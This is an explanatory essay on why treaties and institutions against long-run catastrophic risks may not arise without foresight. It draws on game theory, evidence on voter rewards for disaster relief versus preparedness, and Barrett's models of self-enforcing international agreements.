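# Why coordination on long-run risks may not arise without wise foresight

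## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

A long-run risk is a possible large harm that would mostly occur after today's decision-makers have left office, or whose prevention must start long before the harm appears. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Reducing such a risk generally takes a coordination mechanism, meaning a treaty, institution, rule or shared standard that gets several actors to do what none would do alone. Some scholars of global risk doubt that ordinary politics will produce these mechanisms. They think the mechanisms depend on people who see a danger early and act before they have to.

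Safety at sea followed the ordinary route, in which a disaster prompts rules and governments then keep correcting them. The Titanic struck an iceberg in April 1912, and 1,500 of the 2,200 people on board died, according to UN News' *On centenary of Titanic sinking, UN official urges fresh commitment* (2012). The ship carried too few lifeboats, as the Australian Maritime Safety Authority notes. Nineteen months after the sinking, more than 100 delegates met in London and divided the work among six committees, whose subjects ranged from radiotelegraphy to lifesaving appliances, according to *The International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea, 1914*. In January 1914 thirteen nations agreed on a convention with standards for bulkheads, wireless, navigation and firefighting equipment, as Trade Only Today (2014) recounts. Governments adopted new versions in 1929, 1948, 1960 and 1974. Under the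 1974 version, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object, according to the International Maritime Organization's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*.

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, there was some concern that the explosion might "ignite" the atmosphere in a runaway chain reaction, as the philosopher Bostrom (2002) recounts in *Existential Risks*. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, but people have to make decisions based on what they know at the time. Had the fear been correct, no one would have survived to write better rules for a second test.

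### From harm to reform

The wreck led to the treaty in four steps: people suffered a visible harm, they blamed someone, they demanded that it not happen again, and governments that could now gain by acting reformed the rules. Blame was an important step. The political scientist Deborah Stone sorts the stories people tell about causes into accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent ones. The textbook section *Developing Causal Stories* explains that an accidental cause is nobody's fault, while an intentional cause belongs to a person or group who knowingly did harm. Although the iceberg was an accident, somebody decided how many lifeboats the ship carried, and a rule can change that kind of decision.

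The Cambridge risk researchers Recchia and Belfield point out that many extreme risks could take decades to arise, which does not match the shorter timescales of politics. By the time the harm comes, the people who might have prevented it have retired or died, so they escape blame. Voters also demand little prevention, since they reward politicians for handling a crisis but almost never for preventing one, as the political scientist Drezner describes.

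Rare catastrophes leave people with no examples to learn from. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, draws a contrast with house fires. Records put the annual chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300, so governments can decide how many firefighters to employ and insurers can set a price. Nobody has such a record for events that would end the species. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Wiener (2016) puts rare catastrophes in a category of their own, the "uncommons", for this reason. In a tragedy of the commons, many users each overdraw a shared resource, and societies can overcome it because they live through the damage and learn to act together. They get no such experience from rare catastrophes. Wiener argues that this inability to learn justifies precaution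 more than uncertainty does.

Some harms are also irreversible. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) describes the reactive approach as watching what happens, limiting the damage and then improving the safeguards. This approach fails against an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, because precautions have to be good enough the first time. And the victims may be people not yet born, who cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue, as Leigh says in his Australian Treasury lecture. Their interests therefore affect policy only through the values of people alive now.

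Few risks have all of these features in full. Pandemics recur and leave survivors who can learn. Bostrom himself notes that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that existential outcomes may grow out of many lesser harms that interact, none of which looks catastrophic alone. If so, the lesser harms may serve as warnings, provided that someone connects them. Feedback is broken to varying degrees, and most severely for harms that are sudden, unprecedented and final.

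### Public goods, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Even a government that sees the danger clearly may lose more than it gains by acting alone. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be shut out of it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Suppose ten countries can each pay 3 units for a safeguard, and each safeguard is worth 1 unit to every one of the ten.

| Other countries that pay | Payoff if this country pays | Payoff if it does not |
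| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 |

Whatever the others do, a country is 2 units better off if it keeps its money. Yet each country ends with 7 units if all ten pay and 0 if none does. Enjoying the shared benefit while others pay for it is called free riding. Bostrom adds that, for existential risk, even a single world government would capture only the part of the benefit that goes to people now alive.

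The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure with two players. Its name comes from a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. Here two countries, A and B, choose whether to race ahead with a dangerous technology or hold back. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

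A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they held back. A promise to hold back does not help by itself, because each would gain by breaking it.

Now suppose that both governments come to believe that racing, by either or both, carries a danger with an expected cost of 2 to each of them. Subtract 2 from every payoff in which anyone races:

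| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. If B holds back, A now wants to hold back too (a payoff of 3 rather than 2). If B races, A still wants to race (−1 rather than −2). Joint restraint is now stable, but so is the joint race, and which one results depends on trust. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint gives A an expected payoff of 5*p* − 2 and racing gives 3*p* − 1, so A holds back only when *p* is above one half.

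One game becomes the other when the expected harm to each country exceeds 1, the extra gain from racing alone. If a second racer added more than 1 unit of expected harm, holding back would be the better choice whatever the other side did, and nobody would need a treaty. But only harms that the governments themselves count affect these numbers. If the harm falls on people in 2090, a government today may remain in the prisoner's dilemma even if it fully believes the warning.

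### The argument in premises

With these pieces the argument runs as follows.

1. Most mechanisms that protect people arise through feedback: a harm occurs, people assign blame and demand change, and governments respond.
2. For long-run risks this feedback comes late, comes weakly or never comes.
3. Without it, a government that pays for prevention bears the cost now, while most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.
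4. Nothing else, whether markets, rivalry or good luck, reliably supplies the missing push.
5. To be of use, the mechanism must be in place before the harm.
6. So adequate mechanisms will arise in time only where some people see the danger ahead, give it due weight and act against their short-run incentives in a way that others can join.

The conclusion makes foresight necessary. It does not make it sufficient.

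Premise 3 has exceptions. Bostrom observes that any state with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids without waiting for the others. The premise is also weaker in a stag hunt, where each side benefits from restraint once it expects the other to show restraint. The argument depends most on premise 4, which also has the least support. It is a claim about everything that might take the place of foresight, including a smaller disaster or a mechanism that governments built for some other purpose.

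The evidence needed to support or refute the conclusion depends on how it is read. On a strong reading, mechanisms against long-run risks never arise without wise foresight. One clear counterexample would refute that, such as a treaty that governments signed for commercial reasons but that also limited a danger nobody had anticipated. On a moderate reading, mechanisms do arise without foresight, but typically too late to prevent the harm or too weak to limit it. Recchia and Belfield are close to this when they write that grand changes to political systems "typically" come only after a catastrophe. One counterexample would not refute a claim about what is typical. That would take a series of cases in which ordinary incentives, or lessons from smaller harms, produced rules that were early enough and strong enough.

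Either reading becomes empty if every success counts as foresight after the fact. A fair test has to look for foresight in the warnings people gave and the sacrifices they accepted before they knew the outcome. It also has to allow for luck. For example, nuclear weapons require fissile material that is rare and expensive to make. Bostrom calls this fortunate, and no institution deserves credit for it. No one can study a past human extinction, so the evidence has to come from lesser harms, and judging how far it applies to extinction is partly guesswork.

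### Knowing, weighing and acting

Wise foresight has three parts, and any of them can fail. West reports in *Best In Brief* that the management scholars Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman make nearly the same division for organisations, into recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation.

Knowing means seeing that a danger exists. Leigh remarks in his Australian Treasury lecture that a century ago nobody worried about nuclear weapons or bioterrorism. Rules tend to cover technologies already known to be deadly, and Ladish points out in *Absent coordination, future technology will cause human extinction* that no international process checks whether a wholly new technology is safe. Recchia and Belfield cite some government efforts meant to help, including Britain's national risk assessment, Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future and Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, but say such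 efforts are rare.

Weighing means taking the danger as seriously as it warrants despite uncertainty, without ignoring or exaggerating it. *Learning from Catastrophes* lists neglect of probabilities and neglect of consequences among five common errors in decisions about risk. Exaggeration is also an error, because speculative alarm can serve as an excuse for aggression or for costly and oppressive security bureaucracies. Bostrom warns that bad imitations of foresight could easily raise existential risk overall. This is why the claim is about *wise* foresight rather than just more prediction.

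Many of the best-documented failures are failures to act. The Belfer Center's *Foreseeable Unforeseeables* recounts that epidemiologists had warned of a viral pandemic for decades before Covid-19. They could not give the date, but they could tell how severe the consequences would be. In *Heads in the Sand*, the behavioural scientist Weber concludes that the right response to a crisis is often clear, but that governments able to turn it into policy are missing.

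In practice, failing to notice a problem overlaps with failing to act on it. Bazerman once gave expert evidence in a legal case and came under pressure to alter it. He realized that he might have witnessed tampering only six weeks later, when he read that another expert had reported the same pressure. In the Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), he was asked whether people in such positions fail to notice or notice and fail to act, and he said the answer is often "somewhere in the middle". Busy people partly notice a problem and do not look further, because they expect bad news.

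### Failing to coordinate, or failing to take the risk seriously

Critics argue that people are bad at giving vast but unlikely harms their proper weight, and that it is a mistake to call this a coordination problem. They say people coordinate very well, since strangers on several continents cooperate to make even the most ordinary household goods.

A result that Leigh reports in the Australian Treasury lecture gives this objection some force. The economist Charles Jones modelled how much a society should spend to reduce existential risk from AI. In some versions of his model, spending 1 per cent of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight, and in his baseline version with purely selfish preferences the figure is above 8 per cent. If that is even roughly right, the absence of unborn victims from politics cannot fully explain the neglect, because living people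 already have enough at stake to justify the spending. But the model treats society as a single decision-maker, which would also have no rival to build nuclear arsenals against. A government acting alone would pay the full cost of reducing the risk and share the benefit with every other country.

The two failures differ in what the parties would do if they all accepted the same estimate of the danger. If they would then act, the problem was that they had not taken the risk seriously, and better evidence or persuasion might fix it. If each would still wait for the others, the problem is coordination, and they need some assurance about one another, such as verification that the others are keeping an agreement.

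Real cases fall on both sides. By early 2020 many rich countries lacked enough protective equipment for a pandemic, as Leigh notes in the same lecture. Free riding explains little of that failure, because a national stockpile protects a country's own citizens and requires no international agreement. By contrast, people had predicted the nuclear arms race, and Bostrom cites a report that President Kennedy at one point put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even. Both countries kept building weapons even though the risk was taken that seriously.

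## Why do governments gain so little from preventing distant harms?

Free riding explains little of a country's failure to stockpile masks for its own citizens, so the causes must be mostly domestic. Political scientists use the term "political short-termism" for governments' tendency to favour near, visible benefits over larger, distant ones. The philosophers John and MacAskill write in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* that elected officials usually look only two to five years ahead, and group the causes of this short-termism by what politicians know, what they want and what their institutions reward.

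Some neglect of the future is reasonable, because distant benefits are less certain than near ones. But politicians also misjudge the future, because they respond more strongly to vivid dangers than to statistics and rely on recent events as a guide. John and MacAskill suggest that officials in early 2020 may have assumed that the new coronavirus would behave like SARS and MERS, instead of using its own rates of spread and death. Politicians are also impatient, like other people, and they favour friends, family and community, all of whom are alive now. Even a patient and well-informed politician has to win elections, and John and MacAskill note that scholars discuss electoral pressure more than any other institutional cause.

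### A leader's odds

Suppose a country has a 2 per cent chance of a great flood each year. The chance of no flood during a four-year term is 0.98⁴, or about 92 per cent. A leader who builds defences will therefore most likely leave office with no visible benefit to show for the cost. Without the defences, the leader would be just as likely to escape a flood and could spend the money on something voters will notice.

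Now suppose the defences cost $1 billion, last fifty years and prevent $10 billion of damage whenever a flood comes. Over fifty years the country can expect one flood, so on average the defences save ten times what they cost. Over a four-year term it can expect only 0.08 floods, so on average the defences save $0.8 billion, which is less than they cost. A leader who cares about every dollar saved during her term, but nothing afterwards, will turn the project down.

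Rarer disasters make the gap much wider. If the yearly chance of a flood is 0.1 per cent, more than 99 terms in 100 pass without one. To pay for themselves within one term, the defences would have to prevent damage worth 250 times their cost.

Even a leader who prepares for a flood that does come may receive little credit. If the defences hold, people see high water but little damage. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, point out that voters cannot observe how bad a disaster would have been without the spending. By contrast, someone who receives a relief cheque knows exactly what it is worth.

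### Who pays, and who can undo it

The people who pay for prevention usually know that they are paying. If a city bans building on a flood plain, the landowners lose money at once and have good reason to lobby against the ban. The benefit is spread thinly over future residents, most of whom don't know they will live there. Disaster relief, by contrast, goes to victims who know what they have lost, and millions of taxpayers each pay a little for it. Budget rules add to the problem. Official estimates of a law's costs and savings typically cover a few years to a decade, according to John and MacAskill, so a levee built to last fifty years looks like nearly pure expense.

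The political scientist Alan Jacobs treats these decisions as policy investments, in which a society makes a sacrifice now for a larger benefit later. Private investors usually have a contract, but voters have only the word of a government that may soon be gone, and the next government can cancel the project or spend the money on something else. John and MacAskill, drawing partly on Jacobs, argue that voters who expect this will refuse to make the sacrifice. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) reports that Jacobs and his colleague Scott Matthews found that support for long-term reforms depends on how trustworthy people think the responsible officials are.

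The US federal government did not keep two of its commitments to prepare for disasters, both described by Healy and Malhotra. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, it expanded its work on the city's levees. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran a programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters. The Bush administration cancelled it in February 2001, on the same day as an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was later credited with limiting the earthquake's damage.

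### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra also tested whether American voters reward preparation. They divided federal spending in the roughly 3,100 US counties into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. They then compared the spending in the three years before each presidential election from 1988 to 2004 with the vote for the president's party. Their regression adjusts for each county's usual vote and the national swing in each election, so it shows whether the president's party did better than usual in places where the government had spent more than usual.

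Voters rewarded relief spending. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the county vote, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. Statistical noise is unlikely to explain this, since the margin of error allows for a reward at most about a sixth as large as the one for relief. Federal spending was in line with these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

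A comparison of disaster damage in each county with preparedness spending in the two previous election cycles found that 1 per cent more spending went with about 0.105 per cent less damage. Damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, while preparedness cost only about $670 million over two cycles, so each extra dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. The estimate rises to about $15 per dollar when later cycles are counted, assuming 4 per cent interest and works that lose 6 per cent of their value a year.

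The $15 estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average over projects that governments chose to build, presumably the most urgent ones, so the next dollar would save less. Other estimates are similar. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15, and Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) cites $13 from the US Chamber of Commerce. Even the lowest of these would justify far more preparedness than the government paid for.

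Despite the title of their paper, Healy and Malhotra found little sign that voters were simply impatient. Relief in the last year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than longer ones, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is probably not the main reason voters fail to reward preparedness. Voters did reward relief that went to individuals, but not relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would reward, say, a grant to raise a family's house above the flood line. Whether a benefit is private or public may matter to voters as much as whether it is near or distant.

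A large disaster can make preparedness popular for a while. The year after Katrina, 64 per cent of California's voters approved a $4.1 billion bond measure for flood control. Experts had been warning about the state's levees since before the storm. In New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents in late 2006 put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2 per cent of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The two questions differed, but the drop is very large.

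### What voters say they want

County election results cannot show why people voted as they did. Someone who values levees but never hears about them looks the same in the data as someone who does not care about them, so researchers have to ask voters to tell the two apart.

Bechtel and Mannino asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Among those who received no extra information, the median share for preparedness was 48 per cent. From 1985 to 2010, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness received roughly 3 per cent of the total. The median share in the survey was therefore about fifteen times the government's, even though voters supposedly care only about relief.

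Bechtel and Mannino found no link between living through a disaster and wanting more preparation, whether they used people's own reports or records of damage and injuries in their counties. This casts some doubt on the idea that suffering a harm teaches the public to demand prevention, at least for ordinary disasters. Patient people did want to spend somewhat more on preparation.

Information had a clearer effect. Some randomly chosen respondents read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They allocated about $5 million more to preparedness than respondents who had not read this, who averaged $44 million. Because the groups were random, the message must have caused most or all of the difference, but nobody checked whether the effect would last, or whether it would hold if a politician argued the opposite.

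A second experiment described a dam that would prevent $20 million of damage in a flood, and varied its price. Average support was about 63 out of 100 when the dam cost $14 million and about 68 when it cost $2 million. Such a small difference suggests that many people were expressing a general liking for dams more than weighing costs against benefits.

Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the public and state legislators. The public cared equally about preparedness and relief. The legislators were open to spending more on preparedness, but they admitted to being less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. They also wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief, according to the summary by Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. A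 survey like this cannot show that legislators would win more votes if they read public opinion correctly.

Gilens and colleagues make the strongest case that voters are not to blame. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent chose relief. Before the researchers mentioned either, 30 per cent of respondents brought up prevention and 33 per cent brought up relief. A clear majority of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Bechtel and Mannino likewise found no reliable link between political trust and support for preparedness, so distrust may be a smaller obstacle than John and MacAskill suppose.

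Gilens and colleagues then told respondents about a governor running for re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention, done the same to pay for relief, or done neither. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It also raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief. But these respondents were told what the governor had done, whereas real voters see relief on the news after a storm and may never hear about preventive work such as strengthening a culvert.

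They also looked for evidence outside surveys. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82 per cent of the 11 disaster-preparedness measures that state legislatures put on general election ballots, compared with 75 per cent of the measures on all subjects that legislatures put to voters over a similar period. This shows people accepting real costs, but the sample is tiny, and one more defeat would have put preparedness below the average. Some of the votes also came soon after a disaster. And people could vote on prevention by itself, whereas when choosing a president they have to consider everything from taxes to war.

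### Are voters at fault, or politicians' beliefs about them?

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Healy and Malhotra measured what voters reward given the little they usually know, while Gilens and colleagues measured what people want and what they say they would reward if someone told them about it. A public that likes prevention but rarely hears about it would produce both results. Officials who expect no credit for prevention have little reason to publicise it, so voters never learn of it and don't reward it at the next election, which seems to confirm what the officials expected.

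In the Georgia Tech article, Short says officials are wrong to assume that voters will not reward prevention. He adds that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has bipartisan support and comes with an explanation. This goes further than the evidence. The county results show that preparing wins no votes, so a legislator can be right about that and still be mistaken about what constituents want.

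Voters might reward prevention more if it were better publicized. Project Impact involved local businesses and community leaders, and between 1996 and 2000 the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to them in its counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since FEMA chose the communities and they may have differed in other ways. In their main data, the size of a project did not seem to matter, which is slight evidence against the idea that voters just need to notice prevention. But they had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test the idea properly.

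Voters sometimes punish foresight. In *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini found that members of the US Congress whose districts had been through a hurricane were more likely to support bills for stricter environmental regulation, both in the following year and afterwards. These members also tended to lose votes at later elections. Gilens and colleagues regard climate policy as a poor guide to disaster prevention in general because it divides Americans so sharply by party. But it may be the better comparison for long-run risks, since its costs are local and immediate while most of the benefit goes to other places and other decades.

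So for floods and storms, politicians' mistaken beliefs and the low visibility of prevention seem to explain more than voter indifference does. For distant global harms, voters' reluctance may matter more. None of these surveys asked people to pay for protection against something that has never happened, and the proverb some respondents quoted about an ounce of prevention comes from experience with ordinary troubles.

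### Do firms look further ahead?

Markets can solve this problem for private owners, who can sell an asset before its benefits arrive. Suppose that a forest planted today will be worth $1 million in thirty years. At 5 per cent interest, the right to that sum is worth about $231,000 now. An owner who plans to sell next year still gains by planting, because the buyer will pay for the young trees. Company shares work the same way, since their price reflects profits that the present owner may never collect. A president gets no such reward for starting a levee, because she cannot sell it half-finished to her successor.

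This is an advantage, and it sometimes applies in politics too. If a levee would raise the price of the houses behind it, a homeowner who plans to move away in three years has a reason to vote for the levee.

Prices reflect only the gains that an owner can collect. A company that made pandemics less likely could not charge everyone who stayed healthy. Owners' losses are also limited, because shareholders can lose no more than their company is worth. If a company worth $10 billion does work with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $100 million, a hundredth of the total. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to profit from having predicted it.

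People also neglect dangers to property they own outright. Healy and Malhotra cite figures showing that only 20 to 27 per cent of households in high-risk flood areas had flood insurance between 1992 and 1997, though some may have counted on government relief. Private impatience can also affect politics because, as John and MacAskill note, politicians depend on firms for money and support, and firms with short horizons press for quick results.

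### Would rulers without elections do better?

A ruler who never faces elections might have more reason to prevent disasters, but only if the disasters are likely enough to happen during their rule. In the flood example, someone who expects to rule for twenty years has about a 33 per cent chance of seeing a flood, compared with 8 per cent for a four-year term. The expected saving over those twenty years is $4 billion, so the $1 billion defences are worth building even for a selfish ruler. If the yearly chance of a flood is 0.1 per cent, however, the expected saving is only $0.2 billion, and the defences are not worth building for that ruler.

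Some evidence suggests that politicians act more readily on distant harms when they are secure in office. Gagliarducci and colleagues found that the members of Congress who changed their votes after a hurricane came mostly from safe seats. These members could lose some support and still keep their seats, although it took a hurricane to change their votes. Singapore holds elections, but one party has governed it since 1959, and John and MacAskill credit its Centre for Strategic Futures with making the country more attentive to unlikely but severe dangers. Such a body does not depend on one-party rule, however, since Finland has its Committee for the Future and its governments change often.

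Unelected governments also lose some benefits of elections. Healy and Malhotra cite research from India showing that politicians respond more vigorously to crises where the news media are more active, which the researchers attributed to fear of the voters. A ruler who controls the press can hide a failure instead of correcting it, and local officials may hide it from him. He also may not stay in power for twenty years, and a dictator who fears an imminent coup has a shorter horizon than a senator.

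An autocrat is as impatient as anyone else and knows as little about the future. People not yet born have no more influence over him than over a parliament. His promises may be even less credible than a democracy's, because no court or opposition can hold him to them.

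## Why do countries and generations leave the cost to others?

Even a ruler who expected to govern for fifty years could gain by free riding on other countries' efforts to prevent a global disaster. Countries try to solve this problem with treaties. But no world government can make a country join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it. The economist Scott Barrett worked out that such treaties can achieve little in most cases.

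### Ten countries and one treaty

Suppose each safeguard in the earlier ten-country example costs 3.5 units instead of 3 and still gives 1 unit to every country. A country that acts alone now loses 2.5 units, but if all ten act, each ends up 6.5 units better off.

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) breaks the decision into three steps. Each country first decides whether to join a treaty. The members then decide together whether to act, based on what is best for them as a group. Finally, each outsider decides for itself and never acts, because it would give up 3.5 units to gain only 1.

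If *k* countries join and act, each gets *k* − 3.5. Members would act only if there were at least four of them, because three would get −0.5 each and four would get 0.5 each.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets | An outsider that joins gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 (they do not act) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
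| 10 | 6.5 | – | 9 | – |

A treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability). *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies this test to countries that vaccinate against a shared disease. In its example, only a treaty with four members is stable. If one leaves, the other three would lose by vaccinating, so they stop, and the payoff of the country that left falls from 0.5 to 0. If an outsider joins, its payoff falls from 4 to 1.5. In a treaty with five members, a country that leaves raises its payoff from 1.5 to 4, because the other four continue to vaccinate. Every larger treaty loses members for the same reason.

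So four countries gain 0.5 each and six gain 4 each, for a total of 26 units out of a possible 65. Everyone is better off than with no treaty, but every country would rather be one of the six. Barrett's model does not determine which countries join. If they choose in turn, the first six stay out and the last four have to join, so a government has a reason to refuse early and convincingly.

### Why the largest gains produce the smallest treaties

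The same reasoning works for any numbers. If a safeguard costs *c* and gives each country *b*, the members will act once *k* × *b* is greater than *c*. The stable treaty therefore has the smallest whole number of members above *c*/*b*. Here is what happens with ten countries and a benefit of 1 as the cost changes:

| Cost of each safeguard | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain from the treaty | Total gain if all ten act |
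| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

All ten countries join the treaty only when they have almost nothing to gain from it. When they have the most to gain, the treaty achieves a fifth of what is possible. A member stays only because it expects the others to stop if it leaves. If a safeguard costs only 1.5, any two countries gain by carrying on, so a third can leave without worrying that they will stop.

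A treaty can also attract every country by asking for very little. Suppose each of the ten countries could take a weaker measure that costs it 0.95 and gives every country, itself included, 0.1. All ten would sign and each would gain 0.05, since a treaty with only nine members would leave them worse off. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found that such agreements do little to improve matters when many countries share a resource. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom similarly argued that countries often obey treaties without any threat of punishment because governments avoid signing demanding ones.

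The size of the treaty depends on the ratio of cost to benefit, so higher stakes alone don't make it smaller. If cost and benefit were both a thousand times larger, four countries would still sign, but the world would lose a thousand times as much because the other six stayed out. If the cost fell below 1, each country would act alone and nobody would need a treaty. Barrett thinks the industrial countries were in this position over the ozone layer, because a ban on the chemicals that damage it was worth much more to each of them than it cost.

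### Threats that nobody would carry out

Countries deal with each other year after year, which should make cooperation easier. Game theorists have proved that patient players can sustain cooperation in groups of any size if they can punish each other later. For example, all ten countries could promise to stop cooperating forever if any one of them stops. A country that cheats would then get 9 units in one year and nothing afterwards, instead of 6.5 every year.

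Barrett objects that the other nine would not carry out the threat. Punishing one cheat would mean each giving up 6.5 units a year for ever, and the cheat knows they would do better to meet again and restart the agreement. Barrett therefore considers only punishments that the other countries would want to impose. In the best one he finds, the offender pays for its own safeguard for a year while the others pay nothing, and then all of them resume. Each of the others gets 1 unit in that year. With ten countries, they overlook the offence because each would get 6.5 by doing so. If the world had only four countries, overlooking it would be worth 0.5 to each, so they would rather punish. The largest group that can sustain full cooperation is again four.

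The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that countries mostly keep their treaties because they accept a norm of keeping them, and that sanctions matter little. Barrett worked out what would follow if they were right, by assuming that every country keeps any treaty it signs. The answer was still four, because the norm covers only treaties that a country has signed, and no norm requires it to sign. This limits what verification can do, since inspectors can catch a member that cheats but have no role in a country that never joined.

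Treaties can do better if they change what outsiders gain, for instance by banning trade with them. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on a later paper by Barrett, shows how this works. In the ten-country example, suppose trade between any two countries is worth 0.5 to each, and members refuse to trade with outsiders. If nine countries have joined, the tenth gets 4.5 by staying out (9 from the safeguards, less 4.5 in lost trade) and 6.5 by joining, so it joins. But if only three have joined, another country gets 1.5 by staying out and −2.5 by joining, because membership would cut it off from six trading partners. Once more than seven have joined, the rest want to join too, but with fewer than seven the treaty collapses. The trade ban has turned a prisoner's dilemma into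 a stag hunt, in which countries mainly need to be confident that enough others will join.

In Barrett's model, countries are all the same size, care only about their own payoffs and cannot pay each other to join an agreement. He acknowledges that real countries are unequal, and they may do better or worse than his model implies. For instance, a country that gains a great deal from a safeguard might pay for it alone.

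### When the weakest or the best effort decides

In the examples so far, each safeguard added the same amount of protection. But some kinds of protection depend on whoever does least. Eradicating smallpox required every country to eliminate it, since one that did not could infect the rest again. Suppose a final vaccination campaign costs each of ten countries 3.5 units, and eradication is worth 10 units to each but requires all ten to succeed. No country has a reason to free ride if the other nine run their campaigns, because it gains 6.5 units by running its own and nothing by skipping it.

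A bigger problem is whether countries trust each other to succeed. A campaign is worth paying for only if the chance that all nine other countries succeed is above 35 per cent. If their chances are independent, each must be about 89 per cent likely to succeed. If each is only 85 per cent likely, the chance that all nine succeed falls to 23 per cent, and a sensible government would not pay for a campaign. If one country cannot afford its campaign, the others have a strong reason to help, since spending 3.5 units there would complete an eradication worth 90 units to them together. The Ruhr slides call smallpox eradication the biggest success of international cooperation.

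A single hostile or careless government can also spoil this kind of protection for everyone. If a pathogen could escape from any of a hundred laboratories and spread worldwide, making ninety-nine of them safe would still leave the world exposed to the one that remained unsafe. By contrast, four countries that sign a treaty can achieve something even if the other six stay out.

Other kinds of protection depend on the single best effort. One working defence against an asteroid protects every country, and a second adds little. If the defence costs 3.5 and is worth 10 to each country, any country would build it if it expected no other to. But each would rather get 10 for free than 6.5 after paying, so they may all wait for another to act. Waiting is harmless if the asteroid is fifty years away but very dangerous if it is fifty weeks away. If the defence is worth only 1 to each country, none will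 build it alone. Four of the ten countries could split the cost at 0.875 each, and the other six would be protected for free.

### Would a disaster threshold make countries cooperate?

Some disasters happen only when total effort to prevent them falls below a certain level. This changes the incentives, because one country's failure to contribute can then bring the disaster on everyone, including itself.

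In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), groups of six people played a game for real money. Each player started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If not, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it all, depending on the version they played. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that most groups missed the target. Even with a 90 per cent risk, only five of the ten groups reached it.

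Only the version with a 90 per cent risk is a fair test of cooperation. A player who pays €2 every round keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €4 when the risk is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. At the lowest risk, players could expect to keep more by accepting the risk, so failing to reach the target was not a mistake.

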